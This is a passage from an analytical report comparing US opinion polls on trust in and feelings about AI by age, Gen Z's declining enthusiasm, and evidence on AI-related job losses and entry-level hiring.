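A change in how Pew conducts its interviews matters much less. The surveys up to 2023 were entirely online, and Pew began including some telephone interviews in 2024. That August, 215 of 5,410 respondents (4%) answered by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Even if their answers had differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the overall result would have moved by less than one point.

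### Why Morning Consult found most distrust among the old

On 6 May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults how much they trusted AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reported that 48% of people 65 and over did not trust it at all, compared with 36% of all adults. The share among millennials, who were roughly 30 to 45, was about half that of the oldest group.

In Pew's February survey, by contrast, young adults seemed more pessimistic about AI than older adults. In results published in June, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people 65 and over. Under-30s were also the most likely to expect a negative effect on themselves, by 37% to 28%.

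Both results can be true because trusting AI is different from expecting it to do good. A student may trust a chatbot to summarise a chapter and still believe that AI will harm society. A retired person who has never used a chatbot may not trust one, yet have no idea how AI will affect the country by 2046.

The answer options probably increased the contrast. Morning Consult's four answers, from "trust a lot" to "do not trust at all", add up to 100%, so no one was counted as unsure. Pew offered "not sure" on the effect on society, and 21% of people 65 and over chose it, compared with 8% of those under 30. If everyone who was unsure had instead answered "negative", the share giving that answer would have been 56% in both age groups. Leaving out "not sure" could therefore erase the age gap in Pew's results, but not reverse it.

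Opinion also doesn't change steadily with age. Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular AI brands, with "don't know" as an option, and subtracts the share who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. In March and April 2026, the average net score was 4.1 among Gen Z adults, 17.7 among millennials, 13.6 among Generation X (the generation before millennials) and 9.3 among baby boomers, who are now in their sixties and seventies. The youngest adults were the least trusting, although Laughlin noted that Gen Z gives consumer brands generally low scores. ChatGPT's scores followed a similar pattern, at 12.9 among people aged 18 to 29, 26.3 among those aged 30 to 44 and 10.3 among those 65 and over. Pew's 2026 figures also show more wariness among the youngest and oldest adults than among those in between, but the least concerned group is aged 50 to 64, not 30 to 44.

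Polls disagree on whether pessimism about AI's effect on society is concentrated among older Americans. Laughlin concluded that it is. Morning Consult asked what effect AI would have on 11 areas of life over the next five years, and millennials were positive on balance about all 11, including democracy and jobs, while boomers were negative about ten. But when Pew asked about society as a whole over 20 years, 39% of people aged 30 to 49 expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one.

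The longer time span and broader subject may account for part of that difference, and the samples may account for more. Morning Consult uses opt-in online panels, whose members have also rated technology executives more warmly than Pew's panelists have. Its sample was also small. If it matched the population, it included only about 230 people aged 65 or over, so the margin of error for that group was at least 6.5 points. Pew's survey of 5,119 randomly recruited adults is the better guide to who expects AI to harm society. However, Pew found almost no difference by age in the share who say AI is advancing too quickly, which was 61% to 65% in every group.

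## Gallup's surveys of Gen Z: anger, hope and weekly use

Pew asks people each year whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, while Gallup asks young people about each feeling separately. The sponsors of Gallup's surveys are the Walton Family Foundation, a charity run by descendants of Walmart's founders, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology. Between March 2025 and early March 2026, the share of Gen Z who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, the share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, and the share who said it made them anxious hardly changed.

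### The questions and the results

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between 24 February and 4 March. The baseline is Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 between 6 and 13 March 2025. The age ranges differ because Gen Z was a year older by the second survey.

Respondents rated statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me" and ended with an emotion. They chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. The published figures combine "agree" with "strongly agree".

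For the 2026 study, Gallup defined generative AI as technology that can produce "new content based on what you tell it to do", and gave writing, brainstorming and making images as examples. That covers chatbots but not facial recognition. Gallup doesn't say whether respondents saw this definition, and the questions use only the term "artificial intelligence", so some people may have had something broader in mind.

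| | March 2025 | Feb–Mar 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49% | – |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 |
| Use AI at least weekly | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| Use AI daily | 19% | 22% | +3 |
| Never use AI | 21% | 19% | −2 |

The margins of error were 2.4 points in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026, so the margin of error for a change between the two years is 4.3 points. Excitement, hope and anger each changed by at least twice that.

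The rise in weekly use is just within the margin of error, and the figures are compatible with anything from no growth to a rise of about eight points. Gallup called use "essentially unchanged". The title of the sponsors' press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (Walton Family Foundation, 2026), overstates the evidence by saying that adoption "stagnates".

Use among adults of all ages seems to have grown faster. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Only 48% of Gen Z adults told Gallup they use AI weekly, which is odd because young adults use chatbots more than older people do. Gallup's wording may explain the difference. It asks how often people use AI "in your daily life", and some respondents may leave out use at work or in class. Comparing the two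 surveys is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether older adults are catching up.

### Whether the two years are comparable

Gallup used its probability panel both times and interviewed at almost the same point in the school year. It reached respondents up to age 18 through parents on the panel, and this group made up 42% of the sample in 2025 and 44% in 2026. The published margins of error imply a design effect of about 2.1 in both years, which suggests similar weighting. That design effect is higher than in Pew's polls, and it makes the 2026 sample about as precise as an unweighted sample of 740.

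The changes can't be due to newcomers either, because Gen Z, unlike Pew's 18-to-29 group, is a fixed set of people. Leaving school could have changed some people's feelings, but only about a sixteenth of the generation finishes school in any one year. Even if excitement dropped by 20 points among those who left, the overall figure would fall by little more than one point, so many people must have changed their minds.

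The addition of "curious" in 2026 is a more serious difference. Someone mildly interested in AI might have agreed in 2025 that it made them excited, because "curious" wasn't an option, and in 2026 agreed only that it made them curious. That could explain part of the fall in excitement, but it can't easily explain the rise in anger.

Gallup also seems to have changed the wording of a question for workers. The 2025 question was about the risks and benefits of AI "in the workplace", but the 2026 answer choices referred to "the workforce". The share of workers who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48%. Some of that rise could be due to the wording, because "workplace" suggests one's own office, while "workforce" may make people think of mass unemployment.

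### What separate emotion questions show

Gallup's 2025 results give an idea of what lies behind Pew's ambiguous middle answer, "equally concerned and excited":

| Feelings about AI in 2025 | Share of Gen Z |
|---|---|
| Only excited or hopeful | 26% |
| Only anxious or angry | 30% |
| At least one positive and one negative | 17% |
| None of the four | 27% |

On Pew's scale, most people in the last two rows would probably choose "equally". The group with none of these feelings is much larger than the group with mixed feelings, so the middle answer is more likely to mean indifference than mixed feelings, at least among young people. But about one in six did have mixed feelings, which a single scale can't record.

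Anger and anxiety would both count as "concern" in Pew's question, yet only anger grew. People can be anxious about something that is nobody's fault, but anger usually involves blame. In 2025, 41% of Gen Z felt anxious about AI, 22% felt angry and 47% felt at least one of the two, so 16% must have felt both. That is nearly three quarters of those who were angry. Gallup hasn't published the same breakdown for 2026, so it isn't clear whether the people who became angry were already anxious.

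The agree-or-disagree format probably inflates the reported levels of all the emotions somewhat, but that can't explain the trend. If the sample had come to include more people who agree with everything, both anger and excitement would have risen, but excitement fell.

Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher and lead author of the 2026 report, told Walsh that anger and anxiety are now the most common emotions (*Frustration, Skepticism*, 2026). That is true only among the four emotions measured in both years, because curiosity, which is not one of the four, is more common than either.

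### School pupils, adults and daily users

In 2026, 56% of school pupils used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults who had left school. In 2025, pupils were more likely to feel excited than anxious about AI, while adults were more likely to feel anxious. *Gen Z's Feelings About AI Use in School and at Work* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that 53% of Gen Z adults in the workforce were anxious, compared with 41% of the whole generation. Hrynowski told Axios (*Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026) that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest, and suggested that AI's effect on entry-level jobs might be the reason.

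Hrynowski also told Walsh that pupils become a little less anxious and angry when a trusted adult shows them good ways to use AI. If so, the effect was too small to reverse the trend. Gen Z's mood worsened in the same year that the share of pupils who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. Among pupils at schools with rules, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. But a school can have rules without offering guidance, and only 28% of pupils said their school provided AI tools.

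Feelings differ most by how often people use AI:

| Feelings in 2026 | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Even so, daily users' excitement fell by 18 points in a year, from about 62%, and their hope fell by 11 points, from about 49%. New, less enthusiastic users can't fully explain these drops. The share of Gen Z who use AI daily grew from 19% to 22%, and if none of the added users were excited, excitement among daily users would have fallen only to about 54%.

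The evidence on daily users' anger is less clear. Hrynowski said in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) that the heaviest users were "more angry" than a year earlier, but Gallup reported that their anger was statistically similar. Both could be right, because the 2026 sample included only about 350 daily users, so a rise of six or seven points could be statistically insignificant. If daily users' anger didn't rise at all, anger among everyone else must have risen from about 23% to 35%.

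### Reasons other than jobs

Gallup asked people whether AI would help or hurt certain abilities, but not why AI made them angry. Its *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) gives the full results for the second year.

| Ability | Help, 2025 | Help, 2026 | Hurt, 2025 | Hurt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding accurate information | 43% | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| Coming up with new ideas | 42% | 31% | 36% | 38% |
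| Thinking carefully about information | 22% | 25% | 49% | 42% |

Young people's belief in AI's benefits fell more than their fear of its harms grew. The share who expected AI to help with new ideas fell 11 points, while the share who expected harm rose only two. The share who agreed that AI can help them work faster also fell, from 66% to 56%, and the share who thought it can help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. This pattern fits the loss of excitement and hope better than the growth in anger.

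More young people expect AI to harm critical thinking than any other ability, but this worry didn't grow. Although Gallup says the results for critical thinking are not significantly different from those of 2025, the share expecting harm fell by seven points, more than the 4.3-point margin implied by Gallup's figures. The worry may help explain why many young people dislike AI, but it is a poor explanation for why more of them are angry than a year ago.

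Eighty percent of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would make learning more difficult. K-12 Dive (2026) reported 74% among pupils and 83% among Gen Z adults. Respondents could rate only how likely this harm was and could not answer that AI would make learning easier. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give, and only 34% chose "very likely". The questions that offered both "help" and "hurt" produced about half as much pessimism.

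In 2026, 69% of young workers also said they would trust work done without AI more, while 28% chose work done by a person with AI's help and 3% chose work done by AI alone. The figures were similar in 2025, at 64%, about 33% and 3%. Because the question asked which kind of work people would trust more, the 69% could include people who consider AI-assisted work acceptable.

Another survey by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and the Wharton business school, completed in October 2025, covered nearly 2,500 adults aged 18 to 28. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* that 79% thought AI makes people lazier and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. Even so, 74% had used an AI tool in the past month, and one in six had used one at work after being told not to.

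These worries are more widespread than those in Gallup's help-or-hurt questions, where 38% to 42% expected harm in 2026. This may be because Wharton asked about people in general, while those Gallup questions were about the respondent's own life. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the Wharton research, pointed out that most people consider themselves better than average, so respondents may believe that AI makes others lazy but not them. Rainie and Anderson's results suggest that this is only partly true, since 51% of users of all ages said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using chatbots.

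Rogelberg also took frequent users' lower levels of worry as a sign that anxiety about AI may fade with time. Gallup's second survey gives little support for that, since daily users were about as anxious in 2026 as in 2025, and less hopeful. Frequent users may worry less because people who like AI choose to use it more.

Gen Z also worries about AI's effects on human relationships and the environment, according to *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, an essay by Stewart and Tanner (2026) for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. They cite polls in which 49% of Gen Z were extremely or very concerned about the environmental effects of data centres, compared with 37% of all adults, and 46% of Gen Z workers said AI was making them "dumber", compared with 39% of workers overall. These differences of 12 and seven points suggest that young people share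 most of these worries with older people.

### AI itself or a decade of distrust

Stewart and Tanner argue that young people's backlash against AI continues a decade of falling trust in technology and social media companies. Many of the companies now building AI are ones young people grew up with, and newcomers such as OpenAI have inherited their reputation.

The main evidence predates ChatGPT. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes a survey that YouGov ran in 2018 and again in 2021, with 2,370 people taking part both times. Average confidence in Facebook, Amazon and Google fell by 13% to 18%, more than for any other institution, and it fell fastest among the youngest fifth of those interviewed twice. In 2023, the researchers warned that the public's early enthusiasm for chatbots might fade sooner than its enthusiasm for those three companies did.

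Later surveys also found low trust. In *Gen Z Voices Lackluster Trust in Major U.S. Institutions*, Hrynowski and Marken (2023) reported that no more than one in six members of Gen Z had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in large technology companies. In spring 2024, 49% of Gen Z adults had very little trust in these companies (CNN, 2024). Hrynowski suspects a link with AI and notes that many respondents came of age amid official warnings about social media.

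The timing weakens this argument. In 2024, when half of Gen Z adults had very little trust in technology companies, only 27% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). That share rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Many young people, then, distrusted the companies for some time without thinking that AI was harmful. A slow decline that began years earlier also doesn't explain why excitement fell by 14 points in a single year.

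The evidence also covers less than a decade. The Brookings survey covers three years and three companies, and Gallup began asking about large technology companies only in 2020. The people losing trust may not have been the same throughout. Between 2018 and 2021, Republicans' confidence in the three companies fell over 50% more than Democrats' did, but by 2026 Republicans were the more confident party.

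Conversely, AI may also be damaging the reputation of technology companies. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* shows that 41% of all adults had very little or no confidence in large technology companies in June 2026, up from 32% a year earlier. No other institution in the survey had as large an increase. Over the same year, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. That question covers every business that uses AI, not just the companies that make it.

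Young people's answers also vary too much by topic to reflect only a general dislike of technology companies. While they became less excited about AI, they also became less worried about its effect on critical thinking, and the share of pupils who expected to leave school knowing how to use it rose from 44% to 56%. Stewart and Tanner recount that in spring 2026 graduates booed speakers who praised AI. These included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, but also a property executive and the head of a record label, whom few would blame for social media.

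Existing distrust of technology companies probably made young people quicker to think badly of AI, and it may explain why so few trust its leading executives. But most of the change since 2025 seems to reflect their opinion of AI itself. A pollster could test this by asking the same people every year about both AI and technology companies, and checking which opinion changes first.

### The sponsors and the questions

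GSV Ventures has a financial interest in how schools respond to these surveys. When the 2025 results came out, GSV partner Jason Horne called for "real training, clear policies and opportunities to lead" in a Gallup press release (2025). Gallup's 2026 report similarly recommends "structured, purposeful AI engagement" and does not discuss whether schools should use less AI. The surveys don't test whether more training would improve attitudes, so the recommendation goes beyond the data.

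The emotion questions show little sign of a slant. The 2025 list had two positive and two negative emotions, and adding curiosity gave it more positive emotions than negative ones. An investor in education technology is also unlikely to want to find that young people are angrier about AI and less convinced that it helps them learn.

The learning question gives more reason to suspect that GSV, an education investor, influenced the wording, though nothing published shows that it did. Gallup asked about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", which left room for a contrast with AI designed for teaching, the kind of product GSV might back. The 80% who expected harm were judging only AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster.

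## Young adults' fears and reports of jobs lost to AI

Many accounts of young people's anger about AI point to entry-level jobs. In the Axios and Generation Lab poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, conducted from 29 July to 4 August 2026, 3% said their employer had replaced them with AI. Another 24% said they knew someone this had happened to, and 61% said they knew no one. Talev led with the combined 27%, but added that the actual share of job losses from AI appears to be smaller.

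### Why "someone you know" gives large numbers

The 3% who reported losing a job to AI amount to about 32 people. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 4%, and careless answers could distort the figure more. The three published shares add up to 88%, so respondents probably had a fourth choice, such as "not sure". If a tenth of the sample had picked among four answers at random, about 27 people would have reported losing a job to AI by chance.

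The 24% doesn't mean that AI has cost a quarter of young adults' friends their jobs. Each respondent answers for everyone they know, so one lost job can turn up in many people's answers. If a respondent knows *n* people, and a share *p* of people have lost a job to AI, the chance of knowing at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of the *n* people has lost a job to AI. The table shows the value of *p* that would produce 24%, and how many respondents would know someone who had lost a job to AI if the true rate were 3%.

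| People each respondent knows | Job-loss rate that produces 24% | Share who would know someone if the rate were 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 95% |

The poll's two results are consistent only if each respondent had about nine people in mind. That is possible if they thought of close friends and family, whose reasons for losing a job they would probably hear about. If they thought of a wider circle, the 3% rate is too high to fit the 24%.

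The formula assumes that job losses are spread evenly, but graphic designers know other graphic designers, so some respondents will know several people who lost work to AI and many will know none. This clustering reduces the number of respondents who know someone at a given rate of job loss, so the true rate could be somewhat higher than the rate in the table.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

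Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. At that rate, 4% of people with 30 working acquaintances would know someone affected. For 24% to know someone affected, each person would need about 210 working acquaintances.

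The 3% figure is even harder to reconcile with Goldman's count. Roughly 75 million Americans are aged 18 to 34, so 3% would be more than two million people, over ten times Goldman's total for workers of every age.

Goldman's figure probably understates the jobs lost to AI. It covers only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Companies that fear bad publicity also have a reason not to mention AI. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net reduction of about 11,000 jobs a month from AI in the affected industries, compared with an average of about 5,000 announced layoffs a month.

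Other companies may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, suggests that some layoffs are meant to free up cash for AI investment or reverse over-hiring during the pandemic. Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, also vary too much to be a measure of what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable in those five months, so the drop must reflect the timing of large announcements or the reasons companies chose to give.

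Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had YouGov survey 1,250 employed adults of all ages in almost the same week as the Axios poll. His paper *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* found that about 3% said they had lost a job "due to AI" since 2023, roughly 6% had landed a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Workers often have to guess why they lost a job, however. A designer laid off after their employer buys AI software may not know whether the software or falling sales led to the decision.

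The match with Generation Lab's 3% is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate. Both samples were opt-in, and careless answers could account for much of either figure. Dixon's survey also missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

The answer choices also affect how many people blame AI for losing a job. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 139 people who had lost a job in the past year whether AI or automation had played a part. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports that 4% said AI had replaced their role, 9% said it had reduced the need for their role, 14% weren't sure and 73% said it had nothing to do with their loss. The margin of error is ten points, but the results suggest that asking only about being "replaced" may miss many people who partly blame AI.

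### Expectations of fewer jobs

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than say it has taken theirs. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. This 12-point rise exceeds the margin of error for a two-year change in this age group, which is about 6.6 points. Among all adults, the share rose from 64% to 71%, and 5% expected more jobs.

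Quinnipiac University found a larger rise in less time. Its interviewers phone randomly chosen numbers and ask whether advances in AI are likely to decrease job opportunities, increase them or make little difference. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that in March 2026, 70% of 1,397 adults expected a decrease, up from 56% in April 2025.

| Generation (birth years) | Expect fewer job opportunities | Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | Concerned about AI in general |
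|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z adults (1997–2008) | 81% | 26% | 78% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71% | 34% | 81% |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 67% | 25% | 79% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 66% | 35% | 82% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 57% | not published | 72% |

The last two columns combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

Polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic about jobs than older people. Quinnipiac found that they were, but Pew found under-30s about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64. In May, CBS News found that most people of all ages expected fewer jobs, though younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this. CBS News suggested that familiarity with AI might explain the difference, but Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, observed that the generation most familiar with AI was also the least optimistic about work. Any real age gap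 is probably small enough that differences in wording and sampling can reverse it.

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and Gen Z workers were no more worried than the rest. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which used a probability panel and was sponsored by a progressive advocacy group, found an even wider gap. Only 6% of workers expected AI to replace their own job, while 67% of the labour force thought AI would make workers' experience worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". That wording combines job losses with pressure, so some of the 67% may have been thinking only of pressure.

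Employers have also expected more job losses than they later reported. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents to the consulting firm's 2025 business survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Even so, 39% now expect one in the coming year.

Young adults may fear not getting a job at all. These questions about existing jobs can't measure that fear, because someone who is never hired hasn't "lost" a job, even if AI is the reason. In the Axios poll, 78% said finding a job would be difficult if they were looking today, and in the CNBC poll, 45% expected AI to harm their careers.

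### Evidence on entry-level hiring

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which three Stanford researchers published in August 2025 and revised a year later (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026). They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They score each occupation by how much of its work a large language model could speed up, then sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

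Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore:

0.89/1.10 − 1 = −19%

There are 19% fewer young workers in exposed occupations than there would be if their numbers had kept pace with those in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

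The gap comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. If AI is responsible, most of its effect on young people would not appear in Generation Lab's 3% or in Goldman's count of layoffs.

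But is AI responsible? Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's effect, and several of their own checks call for caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Allowing for that halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to nine. Education could be a separate cause, or it could be the route by which AI does its damage, since chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
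- Exposed occupations were already losing ground from mid-2020, after a boom early in the pandemic. They were back at about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, however, and kept falling.
- A large Census Bureau survey shows a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024 it was two points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

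Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. SIEPR cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

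Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames the gap on a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies keep their staff but recruit few new people. Such a market hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." His remark answers the suggestion that the gap was a blip, but not Slok's argument, because the low-hire market has persisted too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects that market to last another year.

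*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the recent decline with earlier ones. It uses government data to measure how far young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind, relative to both older workers and other industries. The shortfall was about 16% by the end of 2025. In the same industries, it was about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, so a weak job market can evidently produce this pattern without AI. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, which doesn't appear to have happened this time. Meng and Chen conclude that their data can't show whether AI caused the decline.

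Studies that track which companies adopt AI differ on whether adoption reduces junior employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no such decline linked to adoption.

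Whatever its cause, the fall in young workers' employment is too narrow to show up clearly in national unemployment. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that greater exposure to AI was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. Recent graduates' unemployment reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR. Ozimek and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, object that this rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work. They have also found weaker employment among young adults without degrees, which is hard to explain if AI mainly affects graduate office jobs.

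AI is probably one cause of the weak job market for young workers, because the gap has kept widening and is largest where AI automates tasks. How much of the gap it explains is unknown. Young adults who expect trouble finding work have good reason to, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker.

### How far job fears explain the change in attitudes

Job fears probably explain part of the rise in young adults' concern about AI, but less than half. Pew asked about both subjects in 2024 and 2026:

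| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change since 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 73% | +12 | 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 74% | +8 | 51% | +4 |
| 50–64 | 72% | +3 | 47% | −9 |
| 65+ | 63% | +5 | 59% | 0 |

The 2026 levels give little evidence that job fears drive concern about AI. People aged 50 to 64 are as likely as under-30s to expect fewer jobs but are less concerned about AI, while people 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses and the most concerned. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that Gen Z is much more pessimistic than baby boomers about jobs but no more concerned about AI in general.

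The changes since 2024 fit the idea better. The age groups rank in the same order on both measures, with under-30s first and people aged 50 to 64 last. Four groups would match in order by chance about one time in 24, so this is suggestive at most.

The spread of job fears probably explains only part of the 16-point rise in young adults' concern about AI. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points. If young adults who expect fewer jobs were 30 points more likely than others to be concerned, and this difference didn't change, that increase would add 3.6 points (12 × 0.30) to overall concern, less than a quarter of the rise. Pew hasn't published the real difference, but it would have to be about 67 points to account for half of the rise.

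The calculation doesn't measure how much the fear matters to each person. Someone who expected job losses in 2024 may care more now because friends can't find work. The same forecast also affects people differently depending on their age. Pew asked about the next 20 years, which is the first half of a 25-year-old's career, while a 60-year-old will be retired for most of it.

In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most. Losing a job can hurt an experienced worker more than a slow start hurts a graduate, so young people don't necessarily have more at stake.

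The timing is also an imperfect match. In ADP's records, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers had reached about 13 points by 2024 and about 20 by mid-2026, so most of it opened before young adults' concern began to climb again after 2024. Young people may have taken time to notice the weaker market or to connect it with AI. But in Gallup's surveys, Gen Z's anxiety hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 while anger rose and excitement fell, which suggests that young people were worried about more than their own prospects.

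## Whether young adults who distrust AI use it less

Young adults who dislike AI use it less than those who like it, but most who dislike it still use it. The loss of enthusiasm since 2024 hasn't reduced chatbot use among young adults as a group, though it may have slowed its growth.

### Use by age in 2024 and 2026

A Pew survey conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026 found that about half of Americans use chatbots. The age figures come from Gottfried and colleagues, and the share of all adults who use chatbots daily comes from the survey's overview by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*.

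| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Change | Use them daily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +11 | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +20 | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 | 19% |
| 65+ | 12% | 23% | +11 | 7% |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | +16 | 24% |

Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys. In 2024, it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, which would include someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. In 2026, it asked whether people ever use them. The new question probably leaves out some lapsed users, so use may have grown more than the table shows.

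Chatbot use grew more slowly among under-30s than in the three older groups, measured by the number of users for every non-user. That number rose from 1.2 to 1.9 among under-30s, a factor of 1.6, and by a factor of about 2.2 in each older group. This measure is fairer than percentage points because a group that starts at 55% has less room to grow than one that starts at 12%. Some of the difference could be sampling error, and the keenest young people had probably taken up chatbots by 2024. Slower growth would also be expected if growing wariness had put some young people off.

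Talev reported that in a later Generation Lab poll for Axios, 61% of 18- to 34-year-olds had used ChatGPT in the past month, 48% had used Gemini and 20% Claude. In Pew's February survey, 61% of under-30s used ChatGPT, 30% Gemini and 10% Claude. Pew asked about any use, which should produce higher numbers than asking about the past month, so either Gemini and Claude grew quickly between the surveys or Generation Lab's online volunteers use more AI than Pew's randomly recruited panelists. In the Generation Lab poll, 71% felt at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, so at most 29% had become less comfortable.

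### How use can rise while liking falls

"Do people who like AI use it more?" is a question about differences between people at one time. "Does use fall when liking falls?" is a question about change. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, as an invented group of 100 people shows:

| | Year 1: people | Year 1: users | Year 2: people | Year 2: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like AI | 60 | 42 (70%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
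| Dislike AI | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

In both years, people who like AI are much more likely to use it than people who don't. The number who like it falls by 20 between the two years, but the number of users rises by 10 because use becomes more common in both groups.

The example also shows why rising use is poor evidence that attitudes don't matter. If the rates of use had stayed at 70% and 20%, there would have been 40 users in the second year (0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × 60). The decline in how many people liked AI reduced the number of users by ten, and something else, such as better products or pressure from employers, added 20.

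### People who like AI use it more

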